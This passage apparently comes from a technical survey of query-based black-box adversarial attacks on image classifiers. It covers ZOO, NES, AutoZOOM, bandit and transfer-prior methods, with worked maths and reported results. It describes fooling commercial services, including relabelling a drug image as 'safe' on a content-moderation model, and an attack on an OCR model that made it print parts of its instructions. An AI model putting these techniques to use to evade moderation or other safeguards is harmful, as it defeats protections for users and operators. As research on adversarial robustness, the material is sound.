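| 0.1 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| 0.5 | 0.012 | 0.0001 |

The sum of the two is smallest at $h = (3\eta/|L'''|)^{1/3}$, which is about 0.08 here. A real attacker doesn't know the third derivative, so has to find a good $h$ by trial.

### ZOO

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, applied the central difference to a strong white-box attack by Carlini and Wagner. The name stands for zeroth order optimisation, which means optimisation using only the values of a function and not its derivatives. Carlini and Wagner's attack has no fixed budget. It looks for an image that fools the model while staying close to the original $x_0$ in the $\ell_2$ norm, by minimising

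$$\|x - x_0\|_2^2 + c \cdot \max\Big\{\log F_y(x) - \max_{i \ne y} \log F_i(x),\; 0\Big\}.$$

$F_i(x)$ is the probability of class $i$, and $y$ is the true class. The part in braces is the gap between the true class and the most probable other class, and it reaches zero when the two are equally probable. The constant $c$ sets the weight on fooling the model relative to keeping the change small.

Carlini and Wagner had used the network's internal scores, which a black-box attacker can't see. Chen and colleagues replaced them with the logarithms of the probabilities and found this essential, because a well-trained network often gives nearly all the probability to one class. Suppose a two-class model gives the true class 0.9999. A change that lowers the log gap from 9.2 to 8.2 lowers the probability only to 0.9997. On the log scale the progress is obvious. (The logarithm can't restore digits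 that a service has already rounded away, however.)

ZOO uses $h = 0.0001$. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about a fortieth of the gap between adjacent brightness levels in an 8-bit image, so the method needs a target that accepts unrounded inputs and returns outputs with many digits. Chen and colleagues met both conditions because they ran the target networks themselves. They acknowledge that numerical accuracy is a concern, but argue that an attack can succeed with a rough gradient.

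The larger problem is the number of inputs. A central-difference estimate of the whole gradient for Inception v3 takes 536,406 queries, and the white-box attack may need hundreds of steps. ZOO therefore uses coordinate descent. In each iteration it picks 128 input values at random, estimates their derivatives with 256 queries, and changes only those values. The size of each change comes from Adam, a standard optimiser that keeps running averages of each derivative and its square. Chen and colleagues also tried Newton's method, which divides the slope by an estimate of the second derivative. That estimate needs only one extra query, at the current image, for all the coordinates together, but Adam was usually faster and found smaller changes. Rounding may be part of the reason, because its effect on a second derivative grows as $1/h^2$.

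On small images, attacks using finite differences worked nearly as well as attacks with full access to the model. The table gives the results for a CIFAR10 network. The surrogate in the last two rows had the same architecture as the target, which should have helped it.

| Attack | Untargeted success | Targeted success | Average $\ell_2$ size, untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, exact gradient | 100% | 100% | 0.180 |
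| ZOO | 100% | 96.8% | 0.200 |
| Carlini and Wagner on a surrogate | 25.3% | 5.3% | 2.971 |
| FGSM on a surrogate | 76.1% | 11.5% | not compared |

To save queries on ImageNet, Chen and colleagues added three techniques to ZOO. With dimension reduction, ZOO optimises a pattern of 32 by 32 pixels, enlarges it smoothly to 299 by 299 and adds it to the photograph. This leaves 3,072 values to search instead of 268,203. A coarse pattern may not be able to fool the model, so the hierarchical attack moves to 64 by 64 and then 128 by 128 when progress slows. At these larger sizes, importance sampling picks coordinates more often in regions where the pattern has already changed a lot, which tend to be near the main object.

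With the 32-by-32 pattern alone, ZOO fooled Inception v3 on 88.9% of 150 photographs in 1,500 iterations. Chen and colleagues point out that this means estimating 192,000 derivatives, fewer than the image has input values. Each derivative takes two queries, so the attack makes 384,000 queries per image, which took about 20 minutes on their machine. The changes to the photographs were around three times as large as those of the white-box attack.

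They tested the full set of techniques on one difficult image, a bagel that the model recognised with 97% confidence, and tried to make the model classify it as a grand piano. ZOO first succeeded at iteration 15,227, after about 3.9 million queries. Without importance sampling it took about 2,200 more iterations, and without the hierarchical scheme it had not succeeded after 20,000. A test on one image is weak evidence of how much each technique helps in general.

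### Measuring several pixels at once

In *Practical Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks using Efficient Query Mechanisms*, Bhagoji, He and colleagues use central differences to estimate the gradient for FGSM and its iterative version. Like ZOO, their attack uses the gap in log probabilities, but it estimates a derivative for every input coordinate before taking a step.

When the attacker made enough queries to estimate the full gradient, the results were almost the same as with the exact gradient. In targeted attacks on a CIFAR10 network, one step succeeded on 23.0% of images with the estimate and 23.5% with the exact gradient. Ten steps succeeded on every image in both cases, with the same average $\ell_2$ change. The results were also close for a network trained against iterative attacks, where the untargeted success rates were 54.6% and 57.3%.

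A full estimate is hard to obtain in practice because every step takes 1,568 queries for MNIST and 6,144 for CIFAR10. Bhagoji and colleagues reduced this number by random grouping. The attacker divides the input values into random groups of eight and changes all the values in a group together. Two queries then give the average of the eight derivatives, which the attacker uses for every value in the group.

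For the four-input classifier, grouping the inputs in pairs reduces the number of queries from eight to four. If the attacker pairs $a$ with $c$ and $b$ with $d$, the average derivatives are 0.246 and −0.098. These have the right sign for every input that matters, and the signed step of 0.3 flips the decision as before. If the attacker pairs $a$ with $b$, their derivatives of 0.393 and −0.197 average to 0.098, so the attacker moves $b$ the wrong way. The probability of the true class then falls only to 0.634, and the classifier is still correct. Pairing $a$ with $d$ and $b$ with $c$ also fails.

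An iterative attack draws new groups for each estimate, so a bad grouping affects only one step. This fits the results on CIFAR10, where the attacker could change each pixel by up to 8 on the 0-to-255 scale:

| Untargeted attack | Queries per image | Success |
|---|---|---|
| One step, full estimate | 6,144 | 86.0% |
| One step, groups of eight | 768 | 66.8% |
| Ten steps, full estimate | 61,440 | 100% |
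| Ten steps, groups of eight | 7,680 | 99.0% |

Bhagoji and colleagues also save queries by using principal components, the patterns along which a collection of images varies most. The attacker measures slopes along the leading 100 or 400 patterns and estimates the gradient from them. Unlike random grouping, this requires a set of images similar to the training data. For single-step untargeted attacks, they report success rates close to 90% with 200 to 800 queries. But in ten-step targeted attacks on the same CIFAR10 network, principal components succeeded on 81% of images and random grouping on 97%, each with about 8,000 queries. A likely reason is that the 400 patterns stay the same throughout, so every step misses the part of the gradient that lies outside them.

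They also attacked commercial models from Clarifai, an image-recognition company. One model detected indecent pictures, another moderated content, and the service returned confidence scores. Random grouping succeeded on 20 of 21 chosen images (95.2%), with around 200 queries and about a minute per image. On the content moderation model, they changed the label of a photograph of a drug and a syringe from "drug", with a confidence of 1.0, to "safe", with 0.67, using 197 queries and a perturbation budget of 16 on the 0-to-255 scale. The sample is small, but it shows that finite differences could work on a deployed system whose training data the attackers had never seen.

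The attack needed probabilities with enough digits. When Bhagoji and colleagues rounded the probabilities of their own networks to two decimals, no version of the attack succeeded more than 28.0% of the time. They kept the attack's parameters the same, including a probe size $h$ of 0.01. At that size, rounding alone can add an error of 0.5 to the estimated slope of a probability. An attacker who noticed the rounding would try a larger $h$, so the test probably overstates how well rounding protects a network.

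### Random directions

Random grouping moves several inputs at once. Taking this further, the attacker can move all of them at once, in a random direction $u$. Two queries then give the slope of the loss along $u$, which is approximately $g \cdot u$. Multiplying this number by $u$ gives a vector with an entry for every input, and averaging over $q$ directions gives the estimate

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{q} \sum_{j=1}^{q} \frac{L(x + h u_j) - L(x - h u_j)}{2h}\, u_j.$$

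One direction alone gives a very rough estimate. In the four-input example, the probability of the true class has gradient $g = (0.393, -0.197, 0.098, 0)$. Its slope along $u = (1, 1, -1, 1)$ is 0.098, so the estimate $(g \cdot u)u$ is $(0.098, 0.098, -0.098, 0.098)$, which has the wrong sign for both $b$ and $c$. The errors cancel on average if the entries of $u$ are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The average of $u_i u_k$ is then 1 when $i = k$ and 0 otherwise, so the average of $(g \cdot u)u$ is exactly $g$.

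This estimator has more than one name. Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA) usually draws each entry of $u$ as +1 or −1, and researchers later used it to test models whose exact gradient misleads. Natural evolution strategies (NES) draw the entries from a normal distribution and start from a different idea. Instead of asking for the loss at $x$, NES asks for the average loss over a cloud of images $\theta = x + \sigma u$ around $x$. If $\pi(\theta \mid x)$ is the density of the cloud, the gradient of that average is

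$$\nabla_x \int L(\theta)\, \pi(\theta \mid x)\, d\theta = \mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta)\, \nabla_x \log \pi(\theta \mid x)\big] = \frac{1}{\sigma}\, \mathbb{E}\big[L(x + \sigma u)\, u\big].$$

The first equality uses $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$, and the second uses the formula for the normal density. Pairing each $u$ with $-u$ turns the last expression into the difference formula above, with $\sigma$ in place of $h$. The derivation also shows that the method estimates the gradient of a slightly blurred loss, and this gradient exists even if the loss itself has jumps.

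Bhagoji and colleagues compared SPSA with random grouping, their own method, at about the same number of queries. SPSA succeeded on 88.0% of CIFAR10 images and 96.7% of MNIST images, while random grouping succeeded on 99.0% and 98.4%. They write that random grouping also needs smaller changes to the image, which is true of their MNIST results but not of CIFAR10, where its average $\ell_2$ change was 80.5, compared with 44.4 for SPSA. They found SPSA much more sensitive to its settings, so some of the gap may come from tuning.

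### How accuracy falls with dimension

A gradient estimate that is correct on average can still be far off in any single instance. Cosine similarity measures how closely the estimate's direction matches the true gradient's. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. A short argument gives its typical value for $q$ random directions in $d$ dimensions.

Random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular to one another. The $q$ directions therefore span a $q$-dimensional subspace, and the estimate is the projection of the gradient onto that subspace, up to scale. The cosine of the angle between a vector and its projection is the length of the projection divided by the length of the vector.

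To find that length, rotate the axes so that the first $q$ of them span the subspace, and scale the gradient to length 1. Its $d$ squared components add up to 1. Because the directions were random, no axis is special, so each squared component is $1/d$ on average and the first $q$ add up to $q/d$. The projection therefore has a length of about $\sqrt{q/d}$, and

$$\cos(\hat g, g) \approx \sqrt{\frac{q}{d}}.$$

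For a 299-by-299 colour image, $d$ is 268,203. With 100 directions, which take 200 queries, the cosine between the estimate and the gradient is about 0.019, an angle of 88.9 degrees. The same 200 queries on a CIFAR10 image give a cosine of 0.18. To reach a cosine of 0.1 on the larger image, the attacker would need about 2,700 directions, or 5,400 queries, for each step.

Choosing coordinates at random leads to the same formula, because single inputs are also perpendicular directions. In the full image, the 128 coordinates of one ZOO iteration would give a cosine of about 0.022. Groups of eight inputs give $d/8$ directions and a cosine of about 0.35. Random directions are no more accurate than coordinates, and when $q$ is large they are less accurate because they begin to overlap. With as many normally distributed directions as inputs, the cosine is only about 0.71, whereas measuring each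 input separately recovers the whole gradient. These figures assume the gradient has no pattern the attacker could exploit, and an attacker with prior knowledge of the gradient can estimate it more accurately.

The formula also shows that the number of queries a random-direction method needs depends on the dimension of the image, contrary to a claim that appears often in this literature. One step takes $2q$ queries for an image of any size, but with $q$ fixed, the step becomes less accurate as the dimension grows. An attacker who moves to an image with four times as many values needs four times as many directions to get the same cosine.

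### ImageNet and Google Cloud Vision

*Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) showed that an attack can succeed with such rough estimates. It used NES to estimate the gradient and PGD to take the steps. The goal was to make Inception v3 assign each of 1,000 random ImageNet photographs to a randomly chosen class. With an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.05, the attack succeeded on 99.2% of them, using a median of 11,550 queries.

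That is about 4% of the queries needed for a single one-sided estimate of the full gradient. Each NES estimate used a population of 50 probes, or 25 pairs, so by the formula above its cosine with the true gradient was only about 0.01. The median attack took around 230 such steps. If the gradient had stayed the same, the roughly 5,800 directions combined would have given a cosine of about 0.15. The attacker therefore gets a usable direction by adding up many poor ones. Ilyas and colleagues aid this with momentum, which carries part of each step into the next.

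Their theoretical argument for the estimator is weaker than their results. They use the Johnson–Lindenstrauss theorem, a result about random projections, to argue that the length of the estimate is close to the length of the true gradient. The argument does not cover direction, which PGD needs. Strictly, the theorem applies to the list of measured slopes, not to the averaged estimate in pixel space, which is about $\sqrt{d/q}$ times too long, or roughly 100 times with 25 pairs. This error is harmless here because PGD with signed steps ignores length.

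Ilyas and colleagues describe NES as two to three orders of magnitude more efficient than earlier gradient-estimation methods such as ZOO, but acknowledge that they didn't compare the two directly, because ZOO minimises an $\ell_2$ change and their attack works within an $\ell_\infty$ budget. At the time, Clarifai charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500. At that rate, a median NES attack would have cost about $22, and ZOO's attack on the bagel image more than $9,000.

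Some services return scores for only a few top classes, so an attacker can't see the score of a target class ranked below them. Ilyas and colleagues got around this by starting from a picture of the target class. Their attack then moves step by step towards the original photograph, using NES after each step to raise the target's score so that it stays among the returned classes. When only the top class and its score were visible, the attack succeeded on 93.6% of the ImageNet images, with a median of 49,624 queries.

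They tried the same method on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that returned a varying number of labels, with scores that were not probabilities. Starting from a photograph of a dog, they produced an image that looked like the original picture of skiers and stayed within a budget of 0.1, but the service labelled it "dog" with a score of 91%. They report only this one demonstration and give no success rate for the service.

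### AutoZOOM

Tu, Ting and colleagues (2018), in *AutoZOOM*, replaced ZOO's coordinates with random directions and analysed the resulting error. Their estimator uses directions of length 1 and one-sided differences with a step $\beta$, and multiplies the result by a scale factor $b$. If $M$ limits how fast the gradient can change from place to place, the mean squared error satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\|\hat g - g\|^2 \le \frac{4}{d^2}\left[\Big(1 + \frac{d}{q}\Big)\, b^2 + (d - b)^2\right]\|g\|^2 + \Big(2 + \frac{1}{q}\Big)(b \beta M)^2.$$

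The last term is the curvature error, which a small $\beta$ makes negligible. Tu and colleagues set $\beta = 1/d$. But their bound has no term for output noise, and a step that small would usually leave rounded scores unchanged.

The other term reflects the limited number of directions. When $q$ is much smaller than $d$, the best choice is $b \approx q$, and the bound becomes about $4\|g\|^2$. That is not reassuring, because an attacker who guessed a gradient of zero would have an error of only $\|g\|^2$. The bound is loose, however. For a vanishing $\beta$, the smallest possible error has an exact value:

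$$\left(1 - \frac{q}{d + q - 1}\right)\|g\|^2, \quad \text{reached at } b = \frac{dq}{d+q-1}.$$

This confirms the choice of $b \approx q$. It also agrees with the cosine formula, since the directions remove about $q/d$ of the squared error. With 100 directions on a 299-by-299 image, 99.96% of the squared error remains.

Tu and colleagues concluded that an accurate gradient estimate is not worth the extra queries early on. AutoZOOM uses a single random direction per step, which takes two queries, until it first fools the model. It then averages over more directions to make the change smaller, and the benefit levels off at four. They also cite a known convergence rate for such methods, in which the error after $T$ steps is proportional to $\sqrt{d/T}$. The number of steps needed to reach a given error therefore grows in proportion to $d$, which is a good reason to search a smaller space. AutoZOOM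 searches for a small pattern and enlarges it, either by smooth resizing, as ZOO does, or with a decoder, a neural network trained on other images to rebuild pictures from compressed versions.

They compared the methods on 50 ImageNet photographs with random target classes, and all of them searched a space of about 3,000 dimensions.

| Method | Success | Mean queries to first success |
|---|---|---|
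| ZOO | 76% | 2,226,405 |
| AutoZOOM, resizing | 100% | 14,229 |
| AutoZOOM, trained decoder | 100% | 13,525 |

AutoZOOM's saving of more than 99% in queries probably comes partly from updating the image more often. ZOO changes 128 values for every 256 queries, so it needs at least 6,144 queries to change all 3,072 values once, while AutoZOOM changes all of them after two queries. Better gradient estimates can't explain the saving, because random directions and coordinates give the same accuracy per direction. At the first success, however, AutoZOOM's average $\ell_2$ distortion was about three times as large as ZOO's.

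The smaller search space saved at least 95% of the queries on ImageNet's large images, but only 35% to 40% on MNIST and CIFAR10. Without it, AutoZOOM had not succeeded on ImageNet after 200,000 queries. The trained decoder did little better than simple resizing on ImageNet, and Tu and colleagues recommend resizing for most tests.

Query counts also depend heavily on when the counting stops. Bhagoji and colleagues put ZOO's query count on CIFAR10 at about 510,000 per image. Tu and colleagues, who stopped at the first success, measured between 10,000 and 26,000 for targeted attacks on the same dataset. ZOO keeps shrinking the change after it has fooled the model, which probably accounts for most of the other queries.

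### Reusing old queries

All of these attacks discard their measurements after each step. Qiu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Zeroth-Order Optimization is Secretly Single-Step Policy Optimization*, proposed keeping them, based on a link with reinforcement learning. In policy optimisation, a program draws random actions from a probability distribution, receives a reward for each, and shifts the distribution towards the actions that earned higher rewards. The random-direction estimator does the same if the action is choosing an image near the current one and the reward is the loss. Qiu and colleagues prove that, with normally distributed directions and one-sided differences, the estimator is identical to REINFORCE, a classic policy-optimisation method, applied to a single-step task.

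They call the connection previously unrecognised. The underlying identity was already in the NES derivation that Ilyas and colleagues used in 2018, so the newer contribution is the analysis of the baseline. This is the number that the estimator subtracts from each measured loss. In a one-sided difference, the baseline is the loss at the current image. Subtracting any fixed number leaves the estimate right on average, because the random directions average to zero, but the choice of number affects how much the estimates vary. If the loss is about 5 and the probes change it by 0.01, an estimator without a baseline multiplies each direction by a number near 5, of which only 0.01 is useful signal.

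ZoAR, by Qiu and colleagues, uses the average of recent measurements as the baseline. It also builds each estimate from the measurements of the last $N$ steps, so $N = 6$ gives six times as many directions for the same number of new queries. By the square-root formula, this could raise the cosine by a factor of up to 2.4. But the older measurements were taken at earlier images. Qiu and colleagues show that the estimate equals, on average, the mean gradient of the last $N$ steps, which differs from the current gradient by an amount that grows with $N$ and the step size.

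They tested the attack on a small MNIST network. With one common update rule, the plain estimator needed 6,530 iterations on average to succeed. The new baseline reduced this to 3,260, and reusing queries reduced it to 1,100. With another update rule that already smooths out some of the noise, the two changes together reduced iterations 2.7-fold instead of 5.9-fold. These are iteration counts, not query counts. An MNIST image has 784 values, and it is an open question whether the gain would be similar on a photograph with more than 300 times as many.

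*Revisiting Zeroth-Order Hessian Approximation* (Qiu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to second derivatives. The Hessian is the table of all second derivatives of the loss, and it describes how the slope changes as the optimiser moves. Their method, ZoVH, estimates the Hessian from the same queries as the gradient and corrects for the bias this sharing creates. In another attack on an MNIST network, ZoVH needed a third as many iterations as the plain estimator even without reusing old queries, and fewer still with reuse.

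They note in their introduction that random directions can estimate a Hessian with a constant number of queries, whatever the dimension. The same correction applies more strongly here, because a Hessian has $d^2$ entries. In the error bound that Qiu and colleagues prove for ZoVH, the variance grows at least as fast as $d^2$ for a fixed number of queries.

### An attack on text recognition

Random directions need some number to measure, but the output of the model need not contain one. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems*, attacked DeepSeek-OCR, a model that takes an image of a page and writes out its text. The attacker sees only the text, without probabilities or a fixed list of classes. They therefore made a score out of it, by comparing the output for the altered page with the output for the original:

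$$\rho = \frac{2M}{|s| + |t|}.$$

Here $|s|$ and $|t|$ are the lengths of the two texts and $M$ is the total length of the matching passages. If the model reads "total 100" as "total 900", eight of the nine characters match and $\rho$ is 0.89. The attacker tries to lower $\rho$ in an untargeted attack, and to raise the similarity to a text of their choice in a targeted one.

The rounding problem is extreme here because text changes in whole characters, so two nearby probes often return exactly the same string and a slope of zero. The test set-up also rounds each page to 8-bit pixel values and saves it as a JPEG before the model reads it, which can erase a small probe. Sun and colleagues say that $h$ must be large enough to survive this compression. A larger $h$ increases the curvature error, but a smaller one may produce no measurable change in the output.

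They also write that the number of queries their estimator needs does not depend on image dimension, which makes the attack practical when queries are tightly limited. A colour page of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels has about 3.1 million values, so an estimate from 100 directions would have a cosine of only about 0.006 with the true gradient, even if the score were smooth.

The early results are modest. On some demonstration pages, the model repeated itself, cut the text short or printed parts of its own instructions. But in the formal pilot, none of the nine pages in the untargeted test reached the threshold for success, and the attempts to make the model write a chosen text failed. The threshold required $\rho$ to fall to 0.05 or less, which means that almost nothing of the original text remains, so a page could miss it and still contain serious errors.

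## How accurate the estimate must be, and what prior knowledge adds, from 2018

NES attacks succeed on large photographs even though, by the square-root law, their gradient estimates are very inaccurate. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas and colleagues tested how inaccurate an estimate can be before an attack fails, then looked for ways to improve estimates without extra queries. They found that an attacker can partly predict the gradient before querying, and they call this knowledge a gradient prior.

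### How many signs must be right

The test applied one FGSM step of 0.05 to each of 1,000 random ImageNet images. The step used the correct gradient sign for a randomly chosen share of the input values and a random sign for the rest. With 20% set correctly, more than 60% of the images were misclassified.

Half of the random signs are also right by luck, so about 60% of all the signs were correct. The linear approximation shows what this is worth. FGSM raises the loss by $\epsilon|g_i|$ for each input, or $\epsilon\sum_i |g_i|$ in total. In the damaged step, a fifth of the inputs contribute this much and the rest contribute nothing on average:

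$$\mathbb{E}[\delta \cdot g] = 0.2\,\epsilon \sum_i |g_i|.$$

The expected gain is therefore one fifth of FGSM's. The 60% includes images that the classifier would have got wrong without any attack, roughly a quarter of all images for ImageNet classifiers of the time. So the damaged step probably fooled about half of the others, which is a lot for a fifth of the gain.

The gain also depends on which signs are right. Ilyas and colleagues ran a second version in which the inputs with the largest derivatives got the correct signs. If the derivatives are roughly normally distributed, the largest fifth of them make up about 44% of $\sum_i |g_i|$, so the expected gain is more than double that from a random fifth. In the four-input classifier, $a$ alone makes up 57% of the sum.

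An estimate from random directions leans slightly towards the correct sign for every input, rather than being exactly right for some and random for the rest. If the derivatives are normally distributed, a signed step based on an estimate with cosine similarity $c$ has an expected gain of $c$ times FGSM's. To match the damaged step, the attacker needs a cosine similarity of 0.2, which on Inception v3 takes $0.2^2 \times 268{,}203$, or about 10,700 directions. Yet successful NES attacks on that model took only 1,735 queries on average.

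The attacks needed far fewer queries because they took many steps. Each step used 100 queries, which gives a cosine similarity of at most about 0.02, and moved every pixel value by 0.01. The average successful attack took about 17 steps. The useful parts of the steps add up in proportion to the number of steps, while the random parts mostly cancel, so their total grows only with the square root of that number. By the linear approximation, the 17 steps raise the loss by $17 \times 0.01 \times 0.02$, or 0.0034, times $\sum_i |g_i|$. The full FGSM step of 0.05 raises it by 0.05 times the same sum.

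The NES attack therefore achieves only about 7% of FGSM's gain, even less than in the sign experiment. This can be enough partly because the average covers only successful attacks. NES failed on 22.2% of the images within the limit of 10,000 queries, so the average reflects the easier images. It also helps that NES, like PGD, measures the slope again after every small step, so curvature reduces its gain less than FGSM's.

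### The gradient estimation problem

Ilyas and colleagues turned the attacker's task into a precise problem. Given a limited number of queries near an image with true gradient $g$, find a vector $\hat g$ of length 1 that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat g \cdot g].$$

The average is over the attacker's random choices. Since $\hat g$ has length 1, this is the same as maximising the expected cosine similarity.

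Each finite difference measures the slope along one direction. If the rows of a matrix $A$ hold the $k$ directions and the vector $y$ holds the slopes, then $Ag = y$. With fewer directions than inputs, many different gradients fit the measurements. The method of least squares picks the shortest one. Its formula is very close to that of NES:

$$\hat g_{\text{LS}} = A^\top (AA^\top)^{-1} y, \qquad \hat g_{\text{NES}} = A^\top y.$$

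The matrix $AA^\top$ contains the inner products of the directions. If the directions are perpendicular and have length 1, it is the identity matrix and the two estimates are equal. For 100 random directions and 300,000 input dimensions, the eigenvalues of $AA^\top$ all lie within about 4% of 1, so the two estimates are nearly equal.

The formal proof is less convincing than this. It bounds how much larger $\hat g_{\text{LS}} \cdot g$ can be than $\hat g_{\text{NES}} \cdot g$. For 100 queries, the setting used in the $\ell_\infty$ attacks, the bound is $\tfrac{5}{4}\|g\|^2$. The gap can never exceed $\|g\|^2$, because the least-squares estimate is a projection of $g$, so the theorem gives no new information about the gap at this setting, although the near-equivalence is real.

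Least squares is also the best possible estimate if the attacker knows nothing about the gradient beforehand. The measurements determine the part of the gradient in the span of the chosen directions. If every gradient is equally plausible, the attacker learns nothing about the rest, and the best guess for it is zero. NES is then also close to the best estimate possible from the same queries.

This conclusion depends on the gradient being an arbitrary vector. If the gradient has some regular structure, an attacker can use that structure to fill in the unmeasured part. One possibility is sparsity, where a few large entries account for most of the gradient. Compressive sensing, a set of methods from signal processing, can recover sparse signals from few measurements. Ilyas and colleagues looked for sparsity in the gradients of 5,000 ImageNet images, using individual pixels, wavelets and principal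 components, and found very little. They had more success with two other kinds of structure.

### What an attacker can know in advance

The gradient changes slowly during an attack. In an NES attack, the exact gradients at successive steps had a cosine similarity of about 0.9, averaged over 1,000 images. A good estimate from one step is therefore a very good starting point for the next. The similarity fades over more steps, and would fall to about 0.35 after ten if each change were independent of the one before.

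Neighbouring pixels also tend to have similar derivatives, just as they tend to have similar colours. To test this, Ilyas and colleagues divided the gradients of 5,000 images into square tiles, replaced the values in each tile with their average, and compared the result with the original gradient. The cosine similarity remained fairly high even for large tiles.

An attacker can use this by moving all the pixels in a tile together. With tiles of six by six pixels, an Inception v3 image has about 50 by 50 tiles in each of three colour channels, or 7,500 values in place of 268,203. If the tiled gradient has cosine similarity $A$ with the true one, then $q$ random directions over the tiles give

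$$\cos(\hat g, g) \approx A\sqrt{\frac{q}{7500}}.$$

This is about $6A$ times the similarity without tiles, so tiling helps when $A$ is above one sixth. The same regularity explains why AutoZOOM could search for a small pattern and enlarge it.

### The bandit attack

The attack that combines the two priors takes its name from bandit optimisation, a branch of learning theory. A player makes a choice in each round and learns only how well that choice did, like a gambler who sees the payout of one slot machine but not of the others. In the attack, the choice is a guess at the gradient, which the attacker keeps in a vector $v$ and improves from round to round:

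1. Move the image a small step in the direction of $v$, or along its signs for an $\ell_\infty$ budget, and return it to the permitted region.
2. Draw a random direction $u$ and form two variants of the guess, $v + ru$ and $v - ru$, where $r$ is a fixed number.
3. Query the image shifted slightly along each variant.
4. Adjust $v$ towards the variant that gave the higher loss.

With a probe size $h$ and a learning rate $\gamma$, the adjustment under an $\ell_2$ budget is

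$$v \leftarrow v + \gamma\, \frac{L(x + h(v + ru)) - L(x + h(v - ru))}{hr}\, u.$$

(The printed pseudocode has the two losses the wrong way round, which would push $v$ away from the gradient.)

In the linear approximation, $v$ cancels when one loss is subtracted from the other, leaving $2hr\,(g \cdot u)$. The attack therefore takes the same measurement as NES with one pair of probes. But NES starts a new estimate after each step, while $v$ is a running total of all the measurements so far.

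The four-input classifier shows the benefit. In the previous section, the direction $(1, 1, -1, 1)$ gave the estimate $(0.098, 0.098, -0.098, 0.098)$ for the gradient of the true class's probability, which has the wrong signs for $b$ and $c$. If the next direction is $(1, -1, 1, 1)$, the slope is 0.688 and the running total becomes $(0.786, -0.590, 0.590, 0.786)$. The signs of $a$, $b$ and $c$ are then all correct, and the cosine similarity rises from 0.11 to 0.77. The second direction was lucky, but the total also improves on average as long as the gradient doesn't change much.

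For an $\ell_\infty$ budget, the attack keeps each entry of $v$ between −1 and 1. It treats $(v_i + 1)/2$ as roughly the probability that the corresponding derivative is positive, and multiplies the odds by a factor after each measurement. The attacker includes the second prior by storing $v$ as a grid of tiles and enlarging it before each query.

Ilyas and colleagues tested the attack on Inception v3 with 10,000 ImageNet images. The goal was to make the model predict any wrong class. They averaged the query counts over successful attacks only.

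| Attack | Failures, $\ell_\infty$ | Queries, $\ell_\infty$ | Queries on images where NES succeeded, $\ell_\infty$ | Failures, $\ell_2$ | Queries, $\ell_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 22.2% | 1,735 | 1,735 | 34.4% | 2,938 |
| Bandits, memory only | 11.6% | 1,781 | 1,214 | 30.4% | 2,690 |
| Bandits, memory and tiles | 4.6% | 1,117 | 703 | 15.5% | 1,858 |

Under the $\ell_\infty$ budget, adding memory alone halved the number of failures compared with NES. The average number of queries rose slightly, but only because it now included harder images on which NES had failed. On the images where NES succeeded, the attack with memory needed 30% fewer queries. Adding tiling brought another large improvement under both budgets.

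Part of the gain may come from updating the image more often. The bandit attack takes a step after every two queries, while NES under the $\ell_\infty$ budget takes one after every 100. Reusing information from earlier queries makes this possible, since a step based on a single new direction would be close to random.

The results were more mixed on other models. With settings tuned for Inception v3, the bandit attack failed on 17.2% of images for VGG16 under the $\ell_2$ budget, compared with 11.6% for NES, although the bandit attack used fewer queries when it succeeded. On the images where NES succeeded, the reported averages under the $\ell_2$ budget were 999 queries for the bandit attack and 2,938 for NES. That makes the bandit attack about three times as efficient, not five times as Ilyas and colleagues write.

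### Mixing in a surrogate's gradient

Tiles and memory use only general facts about images and gradients. With a surrogate model, an attacker can compute the surrogate's exact gradient for the specific image under attack without querying the target, though this gradient may point in a different direction from the target's.

Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior*, combined the surrogate's gradient with random directions. Their method, P-RGF, estimates the gradient from finite differences in the usual way, but draws each direction so that it leans towards the surrogate's gradient:

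$$u_i = \sqrt{\lambda}\, v + \sqrt{1-\lambda}\; \xi_i.$$

Here $v$ is the surrogate's gradient scaled to length 1, $\xi_i$ is a random vector of length 1 perpendicular to $v$, and $\lambda$ is a weight between 0 and 1. At $\lambda = 1$, the attacker follows the surrogate's gradient.

The best weight depends on how well the surrogate's gradient matches the target's. Writing $c$ for the cosine similarity between the two, Cheng and colleagues derived the $\lambda$ that minimises the expected error with $q$ directions:

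$$\lambda^* = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } c^2 \le \dfrac{1}{d+2q-2} \\[2ex] 1 & \text{if } c^2 \ge \dfrac{2q-1}{d+2q-2} \\[2ex] \dfrac{(1-c^2)\big(c^2(d+2q-2)-1\big)}{2c^2dq - c^4d(d+2q-2) - 1} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The experiments used 50 directions. For an image with 268,203 values, the weight is about 0.013 when $c$ is 0.01 and reaches 1 when $c$ is 0.019. Above that point, the method uses the surrogate's gradient alone and saves the 50 queries. The threshold is low because 50 random directions give a cosine similarity of only 0.014. By the square-root law, a surrogate with similarity $c$ is as accurate as an estimate from $c^2 d$ random directions, so a similarity of 0.05 is equivalent to about 670 directions.

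The attacker doesn't know $c$ but can estimate it with few queries. One finite difference along $v$ gives $g \cdot v$, and dividing this by the length of $g$ gives $c$. To estimate the length, the attacker measures the slopes along a few random directions. Each squared slope is $\|g\|^2/d$ on average, so multiplying their mean by $d$ gives an estimate of $\|g\|^2$. Cheng and colleagues used ten directions, which typically puts the estimated length off by about a fifth, and repeated the measurement only every ten steps. If $c$ is negative, the attacker reverses $v$.

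They attacked three ImageNet classifiers with ResNet-152 as the surrogate, under an $\ell_2$ budget and a limit of 10,000 queries. The table gives the average number of queries for successful attacks. Every version succeeded on at least 97.7% of 1,000 images.

| Target | Random directions | With surrogate | With tiles | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 1,309 | 745 | 910 | 649 |
| VGG-16 | 749 | 331 | 372 | 250 |
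| ResNet-50 | 673 | 265 | 429 | 232 |

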